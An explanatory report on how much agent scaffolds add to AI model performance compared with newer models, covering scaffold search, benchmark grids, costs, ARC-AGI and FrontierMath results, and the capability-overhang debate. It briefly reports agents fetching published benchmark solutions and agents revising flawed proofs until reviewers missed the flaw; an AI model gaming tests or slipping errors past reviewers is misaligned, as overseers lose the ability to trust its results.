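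AlphaEvolve depends on people to define a good solution. The user normally supplies the evaluator, a description of the problem and a simple first program. For the kissing number, a computer can check exactly whether the spheres overlap. Other problems are harder to specify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

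### Automated scaffold search in 2026

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used one model to design scaffolds for other models, which stayed fixed. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reads the code, scores and full records of all earlier scaffolds, works out why they failed and writes new ones. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours.

| Task | Model in the scaffold | Score for comparison | Score with the new scaffold |
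|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9% (best earlier scaffold) | 48.6% |
| Olympiad-level mathematics | average of five models | 34.1% (no examples to consult) | 38.8% |
| TerminalBench-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (better of two starting scaffolds) | 76.4% |
| TerminalBench-2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7% (better of two starting scaffolds) | 37.6% |

The text classification result is the most convincing, because the team measured it on examples kept out of the search. The new scaffold also scored an average of 2.9 points higher on nine other datasets. The search relied heavily on detailed records. The coding agent's typical scaffold scored 50.0 percent on the search examples when the agent could read everything, but 34.6 percent when it saw only code and scores.

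In mathematics, the scaffold finds useful examples among more than 500,000 solved problems. Most of the 4.7-point gain came from consulting examples at all, since an ordinary keyword search already reached 37.5 percent. But the new scaffold raised all five models' scores, including those of four models that weren't used in the search for it.

The gains on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult computer tasks, are much less certain. For Opus 4.6, the improvement is about one and a half tasks, and the team used the same 89 tasks to search for scaffolds and to calculate the final score. The team checked that the scaffolds contained no text copied from particular tasks, but the best scaffold could still have scored highest by luck. If 60 scaffolds were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 4.6 points above the average.

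*SoL-Pi* (2026) cites an evaluation of several scaffold-search methods that found limited gains on new tasks and warned that results can be exaggerated when the search and the final test overlap. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) adds that results are hard to compare because researchers start from different scaffolds and allow different budgets. A search can also test only a limited number of scaffolds, so *HarnessFlow* (2026) organises the candidates as a tree and decides which branches should get more of the budget.

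Scaffold search seems to depend on better models, much as the best chess software for old computers depended on newer computers. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only after coding agents improved greatly around early 2026. They used Opus 4.6 to find a scaffold for the weaker Haiku 4.5, so part of Haiku's improvement came from a more capable model, even though Haiku's weights didn't change.

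## Experiments that separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the model

A search like Lee's can find a better scaffold for a given model, but it doesn't show whether the scaffold or the model matters more. To compare the two, researchers run several models in each of several scaffolds on the same tasks. The results form a grid with one model per row and one scaffold per column.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split every score in such a grid into parts:

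$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole grid, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s average lies above or below it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for scaffold $h$. The *interaction*, $\gamma_{mh}$, measures whether a scaffold suits one model better than it suits the others. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the variation between repeated runs.

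Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 22 combinations of model and scaffold on three benchmarks. These are four of their results on 63 difficult command-line tasks:

| Tasks solved | OpenHands scaffold | PI scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

The models' averages are each 3.5 tasks from the overall average of 31, and the scaffolds' averages are each 2.5 tasks from it. If the two effects simply added, Opus 5 would have solved 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks in OpenHands. It solved 36, so the interaction between model and scaffold is 6. Measured in squares, as is usual, the interaction accounts for about 66 percent of the variation ($36/54.5$), the model for 22 percent and the scaffold for 11 percent. Which model is better here depends on the scaffold. OpenHands and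 PI produce the largest reversal between these two models, so most grids are less extreme.

Several things can distort such a comparison. If each combination of scaffold and model is run only once, chance gets counted as interaction between the two. A scaffold can also score badly because it was poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, mention one that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one. They had to discard some of their own early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access had fetched the published solution in 71 percent of their attempts. If a scaffold is tested on only one benchmark, a high score may reflect a good scaffold or an easy benchmark.

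### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

In 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which reports the accuracy and cost of agents on benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and science. HAL typically runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one built for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

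The benefit varied widely. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own programs consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the specialised scaffold improved some models and made others worse.

To compare scaffolds with models, the team predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which explained about 52 percent of the variation in accuracy. Adding the identity of the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

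That method probably favours scaffolds. More capable models tend to cost more, so when the analysis adjusts for cost first, it removes part of the models' effect. Most of the scaffolds also run on only one benchmark, so the calculation can fit a separate scaffold effect to each benchmark, but it has to give a model the same effect on all of them. Gundlach and colleagues also note that their results are relative to one general-purpose scaffold, and that specialised scaffolds would have looked much better against a baseline without tools. They add that the specialised scaffolds may be so closely fitted to their benchmarks that they would do worse elsewhere, and they call the analysis a first pass.

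The answer also depends on which models are compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that scaffolds often matter more than the choice of model on long tasks, but only among models of similar ability. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same scaffold, while a change of scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. Adding a much weaker model would have widened the range and could have reversed the conclusion.

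Wang and colleagues ran a more balanced experiment, testing every combination of five models and five scaffolds three times on 107 medical tasks. The scaffolds and their interactions with the models accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and the models and chance accounted for the rest. Both this figure and the MIT team's result depend on which models and scaffolds were tested, so neither is a general measure of how much scaffolds matter.

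### One scaffold, two opposite results

Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, nearly doubled one model's score on one benchmark and made no clear difference to the same model on another set of tasks. The doubling occurred on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to rerun the code behind published scientific papers and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by HAL's developers, compares it with CORE-Agent, the scaffold they had used for this benchmark:

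| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with CORE-Agent, which made it look worse than the older Opus 4.1, but 78 percent with Claude Code. Its score then rose to 95 percent because the developers corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that nobody could reproduce any more. The change of scaffold explains at most the rise from 42 to 78 percent, since correct grading might also have raised the score with CORE-Agent.

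In February 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for a similar gain in *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. For Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop. For GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's scaffold Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several possible actions before each step.

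METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code in 50.7 percent of them, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex in 14.5 percent, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many *tokens* (the short pieces of text that models read and write) barely changed the horizon.

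The quality of the baseline explains part of the contrast with CORE-Bench. METR had preliminary evidence that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it compared each commercial scaffold with the stronger of its own two scaffolds for that model. CORE-Agent may have been an unusually weak baseline for Opus 4.5. HAL's developers suspect that its detailed instructions, which had worked well for less capable models, hindered a more capable one. With GPT-5, Codex's advantage also seems to depend on the baseline. Codex did not beat Triframe in METR's comparison, but *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on the TerminalBench-2 leaderboard GPT-5 scored 49.6 percent with Codex and 33.9 percent with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Leaderboard entries can differ in more than the scaffold, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

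The type of task also matters. METR's agents work alone for long periods, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of trying another approach. METR's versions of both scaffolds were also somewhat rough, and METR thinks small changes could have made the agents moderately better.

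### How much is chance, and how much is a missing feature?

Liu and Han tested seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on real software tasks. They also repeated many runs with nothing altered, because an unchanged agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13 percent of the outcomes. Changing the scaffold also changed 13 percent, while changing the model changed 26 percent.

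They also used a larger set of 445 tasks, on which small differences are easier to detect. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model on these tasks, the difference was almost certainly no larger than 5 points. A single run could still be misleading. With one DeepSeek model, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, one scaffold scored 3.4 points below another. That gap was statistically significant in the second run alone, but not when Liu and Han combined both runs.

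Some combinations of scaffold and model did differ by more than chance would explain. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds with one Qwen model, yet 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. The loss with Qwen seems to come from how OpenCode handled replies that reached the maximum length. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended that way. With a higher maximum, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although the increase could be due to chance.

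Li and colleagues traced several of the large differences they found to similar details. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided this problem by setting its own limits. Li and colleagues scored only one run per task, but chance is very unlikely to explain why Opus 5 solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands. If a rerun changes 13 percent of outcomes, it changes about eight of the 63, and some of those changes are improvements that offset losses.

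A missing time limit or an overly strict stopping rule can make a model fail many tasks, and fixing it can look like a large gain in ability. But each fix helps only once, so the gap between the best and worst scaffolds overstates how much a user with a reasonably good one can still gain.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the gain from matching the scaffold to the model. It tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports. The best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models and 39.2 points apart for the tenth, a small Qwen model. The team then used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model and tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one good scaffold for all the models, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by only 2.5 to 2.7 points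 and left the average score almost unchanged.

### Do better models need less help?

If more capable models depend less on their scaffolds, the gains from using a model better should shrink as models improve. Yao and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The scores of models with higher averages varied less between scaffolds, though the share of tasks these models completed in full still varied considerably.

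In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same pattern before collecting any data, but his results contradicted the prediction. He ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the experiment, answered 56 percent correctly with ReAct and 84 percent with a scaffold that separates planning, acting and rating. This 28-point gap was the largest in the experiment. On the easier questions, Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were only 3 points apart.

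The 28-point gap is uncertain. It excludes runs that a software fault at the provider interrupted, and when Starace counted those as wrong answers, the gap shrank to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning and rating. Starace also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to save money, and a separate planning stage may add less when a model already plans for itself.

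Models from other companies gained less. The gap on the harder questions was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Capability alone therefore doesn't predict how much a model gains from a more elaborate scaffold.

Task type may explain why Yao's and Starace's results differ in direction. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in both mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode. When the task was repairing a specific fault in a program, OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models. On more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, only the stronger models could reliably use its additional features. Starace's easy and hard questions show a similar split among Anthropic's models. A strong model may need no help with a small repair but benefit from more structure on a long project. But Hu and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning, so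 both studies may overstate how much complex scaffolds help models as people normally use them.

Adding features to a scaffold doesn't always help. Hu's team added components one at a time to a minimal scaffold and asked agents to write complete programs. Better file tools and assistants with specific jobs, such as testing, gave the most consistent gains. General-purpose assistants and summaries of earlier work could lower the score. Together, all the components raised the scores of two strong models by 6 to 7 points.

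### Large differences in cost

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different amounts of computation. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, or four tasks. The number of tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold:

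| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose | 48% | 28,142 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Goose | 38% | 36,950 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | OpenCode | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The agents took a similar number of steps in both scaffolds, so the difference lies mainly in how much text each step involves or in how the scaffolds count it, and Vats and Golev mention both possibilities. The counting may matter a lot, because Yao and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they tested the same two scaffolds on other tasks. There, Goose used about three-quarters as many tokens as OpenCode and cost slightly more.

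A 40-fold difference in tokens produces a smaller difference in price, because most of the input at each step repeats the earlier conversation, and providers charge much less for text they have already processed. Two providers in Liu and Han's study charged 3 and 29 percent of the normal input price for such text. The most expensive scaffold in the study cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10 percent more with Claude Opus 5.5.

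Even so, changing the scaffold can save a lot of money without lowering performance. In Li's experiment, GPT-6 Astra solved 60 percent of the command-line tasks with PI at $4.66 per task, and 52 percent with DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94. Cheaper runs are progress because the same budget pays for more work, but they don't necessarily let the model do anything it couldn't do before. This is why measuring cost can reveal a huge effect where measuring accuracy reveals almost none.

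### Models trained for a particular way of working

AI companies can train a model inside the scaffold they will later sell with it. HAL's developers suggest this as one reason Opus 4.5 did so well with Claude Code, and Gundlach and colleagues think it could give AI companies an advantage over independent scaffold builders. Such a gain comes only partly from better use of a fixed model, because the company has already adjusted the model's weights to suit the scaffold.

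However, a company's own scaffold is not always the best for its models. In Li's experiment, Claude Code gave Opus 5 its highest score on two of three benchmarks, but Codex did not give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of them. In Liu and Han's experiment, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Training may matter more when a scaffold removes something the model has learned to rely on.

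ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, provides a dramatic example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the organisation behind the benchmark, compares two scaffolds. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both at several levels of reasoning effort:

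| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less.

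OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's usual scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

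Whether the Standard harness is a fair baseline depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize uses it to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and uses the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

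That 92-point difference combines a better model with a better scaffold. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 54.9 points, and then switching to the Provider Adapter adds another 37.2. The split might be different if the scaffold changed first, but calculating it would require Sol's score on the same games with the Provider Adapter. The closest available figure is Sol's 38.3 percent on the public games with OpenAI's improved settings. That is well below the 62.7 percent Astra scored in the Standard harness, although the games were different.

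## Whether new models overtake the gains from better application

On ARC-AGI-3, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score more than the better scaffold did. People who work on application often find a way to get more out of a model, and soon afterwards a new model does as well without their help. How long their lead lasts depends on the size of the gain and on how fast models improve.

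### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that an improvement in application brings a one-time gain of $G$, measured as a compute-equivalent gain, and that new models improve $g$-fold a year in the same unit. New models then catch up after

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

The growth factor $g$ has two parts. Developers use more computation to train each generation of models, and better algorithms and data make that computation more effective. If training computation grows 5-fold a year and software makes it 3 to 6 times as effective, $g$ is between 15 and 30. A 5-fold gain then gives a lead of six to seven months, and a 20-fold gain gives 11 to 13 months. The lead grows with the logarithm of the gain, so squaring the gain only doubles the lead.

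Cost savings work the same way. If the price of a given level of performance falls 10-fold a year, a scaffold that cuts costs 100-fold, as in the most extreme cases the MIT team found, matches two years of price declines.

For an old model to stay ahead of new ones, the gains from application have to keep pace with $g$. With $g = 15$, engineers would need another 5-fold gain every seven months. The crew at the steel mill Hendel and Spiegel studied took eleven years to nearly double its output, which was impressive because much better furnaces were not appearing every few months.

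### How certain are the rates?

The 6-fold figure for software comes from a statistical comparison of many models. Ho and his co-authors combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a single capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

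A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the team then compared this trend with the computation used in training and concluded that each year developers need about a sixth of the computation they needed the year before to reach the same capability.

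Other published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates. Its author's best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Companies often keep secret how much computation they use for training, and the estimates don't fully capture progress in post-training. Some estimates also assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is false.

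The 5-fold growth in training computation is an assumption too, and may be too high for recent models. The post in Epoch AI's newsletter notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. The table shows how much the lead depends on these rates:

| Software progress per year | Growth in training computation per year | $g$ | Lead from a 5-fold gain | Lead from a 20-fold gain |
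|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | none | 2 | 28 months | 52 months |
| 10-fold | none | 10 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 15 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 6-fold | 5-fold | 30 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 50-fold | 5-fold | 250 | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |

The two rates are also linked. The newsletter describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computation. Developers get the full benefit of improvements like this only if they also train larger models, so a halt in the growth of computation would probably slow software progress too.

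How fast prices fall is also uncertain. If they fall only 3-fold a year, a 100-fold saving equals more than four years of price declines.

Time horizons offer another way to estimate the lead from a scaffold, since a compute-equivalent gain often has no meaningful value for scaffolds. Ho and colleagues estimate that their capability trend corresponds to time horizons doubling about every five months, so a scaffold that doubled a model's time horizon would be worth about five months of progress. In METR's comparison, Claude Code and Codex did not clearly increase time horizons over METR's own scaffolds, so by this measure they provided almost no lead on those tasks.

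### A short lead on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses. In the benchmark's human testing, each puzzle was solved by at least two people.

In early 2026 the leading system came from an independent researcher. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a scaffold around three existing models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. It works in three steps:

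1. The models produce up to 29 solutions to each puzzle. In some attempts they read the grids as text, in others they look at slightly distorted pictures of them, and in others they write a program that transforms the grid. If the early attempts agree, the system skips the rest.
2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the solutions, together with the reasoning behind them, and choose the best two.
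3. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one. The two grids with the most points become the final guesses.

Land avoided a simple vote because most attempts at the hardest puzzles contain the same mistake. On the public puzzles, his judges got seven more of the 167 test grids right than a vote would have.

On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced that the system had solved 72.9 percent of a set of unpublished puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone had solved 52.9 percent at $1.90. Nine days later, Google announced an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6 percent, a result ARC Prize had verified (9to5Google, 2026).

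Nine days understates Land's lead because it counts from the official result, which came seven weeks after he submitted his system on 15 December. Counted from submission, the lead lasted about two months, still less than the several months he had spent developing the system.

A week after the Deep Think announcement, Google released the model behind it, described in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* as the "upgraded core intelligence". Without Deep Think, the model solved 77 percent of the puzzles at $0.96 each, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. This single model beat Land's combination of three at about a fortieth of the cost. Prices on one benchmark can evidently fall much faster than 10-fold a year, although failed requests to the companies' servers probably added to the high cost of Land's system.

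Something similar happened three months earlier. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) notes that Gemini 3 Pro and the first Gemini 3 Deep Think scored far higher than two earlier scaffolded systems on the same benchmark.

### How much of Deep Think is application?

Deep Think is partly a form of application. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, about an earlier version, describes how the model explores many ideas in parallel, revises or combines them, and takes longer to answer. This uses extra inference compute, much like Land's 29 attempts. But Google also changed the model's weights by using reinforcement learning to train it to make use of the extra reasoning.

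The scores roughly show how much Deep Think and the new model each contributed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro alone, and Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, reports 45.1 percent for the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think.

| ARC-AGI-2 score | Model alone | With Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 31.1% | 45.1% |
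| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 77% | 84.6% |

A model that already scores 77 percent has less room to gain points, so it is better to compare the *odds*, the number of puzzles solved for each one failed. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, a given increase in capability always multiplies the odds by the same factor. Deep Think multiplied the odds by 1.8 with the older model and by 1.6 with the newer one. Switching to the newer model multiplied them by 7.4 without Deep Think and by 6.7 with it.

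The two models came out about three months apart. If we use the odds as the unit in the lead-time formula, the first Deep Think was worth

$$\frac{\ln 1.8}{\ln 7.4} \times 3 \text{ months} \approx 0.9 \text{ months}$$

By the same calculation, Land's system was worth about 1.3 months, since it multiplied the odds of GPT-5.2 alone by 2.4. These estimates are probably too low for most application work, because Gemini 3.1 Pro made an unusually large gain on a benchmark that AI companies watch closely. The comparison is also rough because the first Deep Think could run code, and Google may have changed other parts of the system between versions.

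### Four months on FrontierMath

A lead in mathematics lasted longer. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers designed as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) reported that a Google DeepMind scaffold built on Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 percent. The model alone had scored 19 percent.

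In the AI co-mathematician, a coordinating agent divides a project among other agents, which search the literature, write programs and attempt proofs, while reviewers look for errors. The agents run on commercially available models without special training, mostly Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Deep Think available for proofs. In an internal test, the system turned a problem about geometric tilings into a satisfiability problem and gave it to a SAT solver, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think on their own attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was much harder.

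Epoch AI entered the FrontierMath problems itself, so the developers could not see them. But the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro was uneven. The AI co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, while Epoch AI's standard scaffold limits tokens, so some of the gain probably came from more computation rather than better organisation. Zheng and colleagues also found that agents occasionally revised a flawed argument until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw.

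Four months later GPT-6 Astra scored about 98 percent on a corrected version of the set, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are hard to compare exactly, because an error in the original answer key may have caused a correct answer from the AI co-mathematician to be marked wrong. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

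Two episodes are too few to establish how long a typical lead lasts. Both took place on prominent benchmarks, where AI companies have strong reasons to improve their models. A scaffold that handles one company's unusual invoices may keep its advantage longer, because no developer is trying to beat it.

### Why models absorb scaffolds

In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a pattern he called the "bitter lesson". As the economics website Econlib summarises it, researchers keep trying to build human expertise into AI systems, but general methods that use more computation keep beating those systems. For example, AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, surpassed programs that relied on human knowledge. In image recognition, programmers once designed rules for detecting edges and shapes, but neural networks trained on many images did better.

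A scaffold that tells a model how to solve a problem contains human expertise of this kind. Land found that prescribing a way of reasoning made his system worse because the attempts became too similar. The detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may have held back Claude Opus 4.5 for a related reason. But Sutton's lesson doesn't count against scaffolds that make many attempts and search among them, because they also turn extra computation into better results. Computers came to beat people at chess through brute-force search.

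Developers can train new models to do what earlier models needed scaffolds to do. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of a set of tasks on the first attempt and 50 percent within ten attempts. A developer can collect the successful attempts and train the next model on them, so that it solves more of the tasks the first time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and developers now train models to do it. VentureBeat reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro incorporates techniques from Deep Think, which would help explain why the model did so well without Deep Think.

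Developers can also let a model practise with a search engine or a command line during reinforcement learning. If the model earns a reward only when its program passes the tests, it may learn to run the tests and correct its mistakes without a scaffold that prompts it to. Some companies even train a model inside the scaffold they will sell with it.

Some parts of a scaffold have to stay outside the model. Training that ended in June can't teach a model what a customer ordered in July, and training can't give it permission to access the company's accounts. Better models are therefore more likely to replace a scaffold's instructions and ways of reasoning than its current records and access to other systems.

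### The dispute over an overhang

People who work on AI safety disagree about the size of the *overhang*, meaning how much more existing models could do if people used them better. Those who think it is large argue that people know much more about using AI models than they did three years ago, so in another three years they will probably know how to get far more out of today's models. If so, safety tests underestimate what existing models can do.

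Sceptics point out that METR put a lot of work into scaffolds for its own tests. These scaffolds beat many commercial ones of the time on those tests, yet METR gained less from them than it would have gained by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. With $g$ between 15 and 30, six months of progress is about a 4- to 5-fold gain, so by this argument METR's scaffolds gave a smaller gain than that. The sceptics doubt that the best scaffold of three years later would have changed this result drastically.

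METR's experience is good evidence about programming tasks with clear tests, but developers have worked hardest on those tasks and given other uses much less attention. After one of its models made many mistakes while running a small shop, Anthropic thought more careful instructions and better business tools could fix many of them. Some sceptics accept that models could do better at such messy work but expect the overhang to be limited, because a model with good tools probably won't do much better at messy tasks than it already does at the easily checked tasks it trained on.

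The sceptics' comparison also depends on what "existing model" means. If it means fixed weights, better post-training produces a new model, and METR's experience suggests that scaffolds alone could not keep up with new models. If it means a fixed base model, better post-training counts as application, and waiting six months for it uses up some of the overhang. On that definition, reasoning models show that the overhang in base models was large. The case for a big overhang is therefore much stronger when the overhang includes gains from further training.

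A poor scaffold can hide a lot of a model's ability. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without changing its weights. But the new settings mostly removed a handicap, so a user who already has a reasonable scaffold can't expect a similar gain.

### New models bring new application work

Earlier application work can remain useful when a new model arrives. Land developed his approach on older models, then moved it to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Preview. He expects the same design to score higher with stronger models, although he thinks its lead over the best single model will shrink. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed also worked with a newer model that wasn't used in the search.

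New models can also make new kinds of scaffold worthwhile. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook Land's system in February 2026, and three months later a new scaffold built mainly around it more than doubled the model's score on FrontierMath. A much weaker model would probably have gained little from the same scaffold, because its agents would have made too many mistakes during a long project. Lee and colleagues think automated scaffold search became practical only once coding agents had improved.

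If people can find another gain of $G$ for every new model, the best available system after $t$ years performs at a level of

$$G \times g^{t}$$

With $G = 5$ and $g = 15$, people with the best scaffolds stay about seven months ahead of those who use new models without them. Their lead doesn't grow, because the pace of progress still depends on $g$. Better application would increase that pace only if each new model gained more from it than the last, or if better scaffolds helped developers build better models sooner.

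The evidence is mixed on whether the gains from better application are growing. Deep Think raised the odds of solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle by a slightly smaller factor with the newer Gemini model than with the older one. But in Starace's experiment, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a complex scaffold on hard questions. Scaffolds may keep adding a lot to new models on difficult work, even as those models become able to do easier tasks without them.

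## What users and firms gain from AI models over time

People can also get more out of an unchanged model by learning what to ask it, which tasks to give it and how to check its work. This learning is difficult to measure because developers release new models so often that someone with a year's experience of AI is also using much better models than at the start. According to OpenAI, for example, use of its agent Codex grew as Codex became more capable.

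### Experience, better models and early starters

Suppose that three things affect how much people get done with AI:

- $\lambda$ is the percentage gain from each extra month of experience.
- $\mu$ is the percentage gain from each month of improvement in the models.
- $\kappa$ is the percentage by which people who start a month earlier would do better anyway, for instance because they are more technical.

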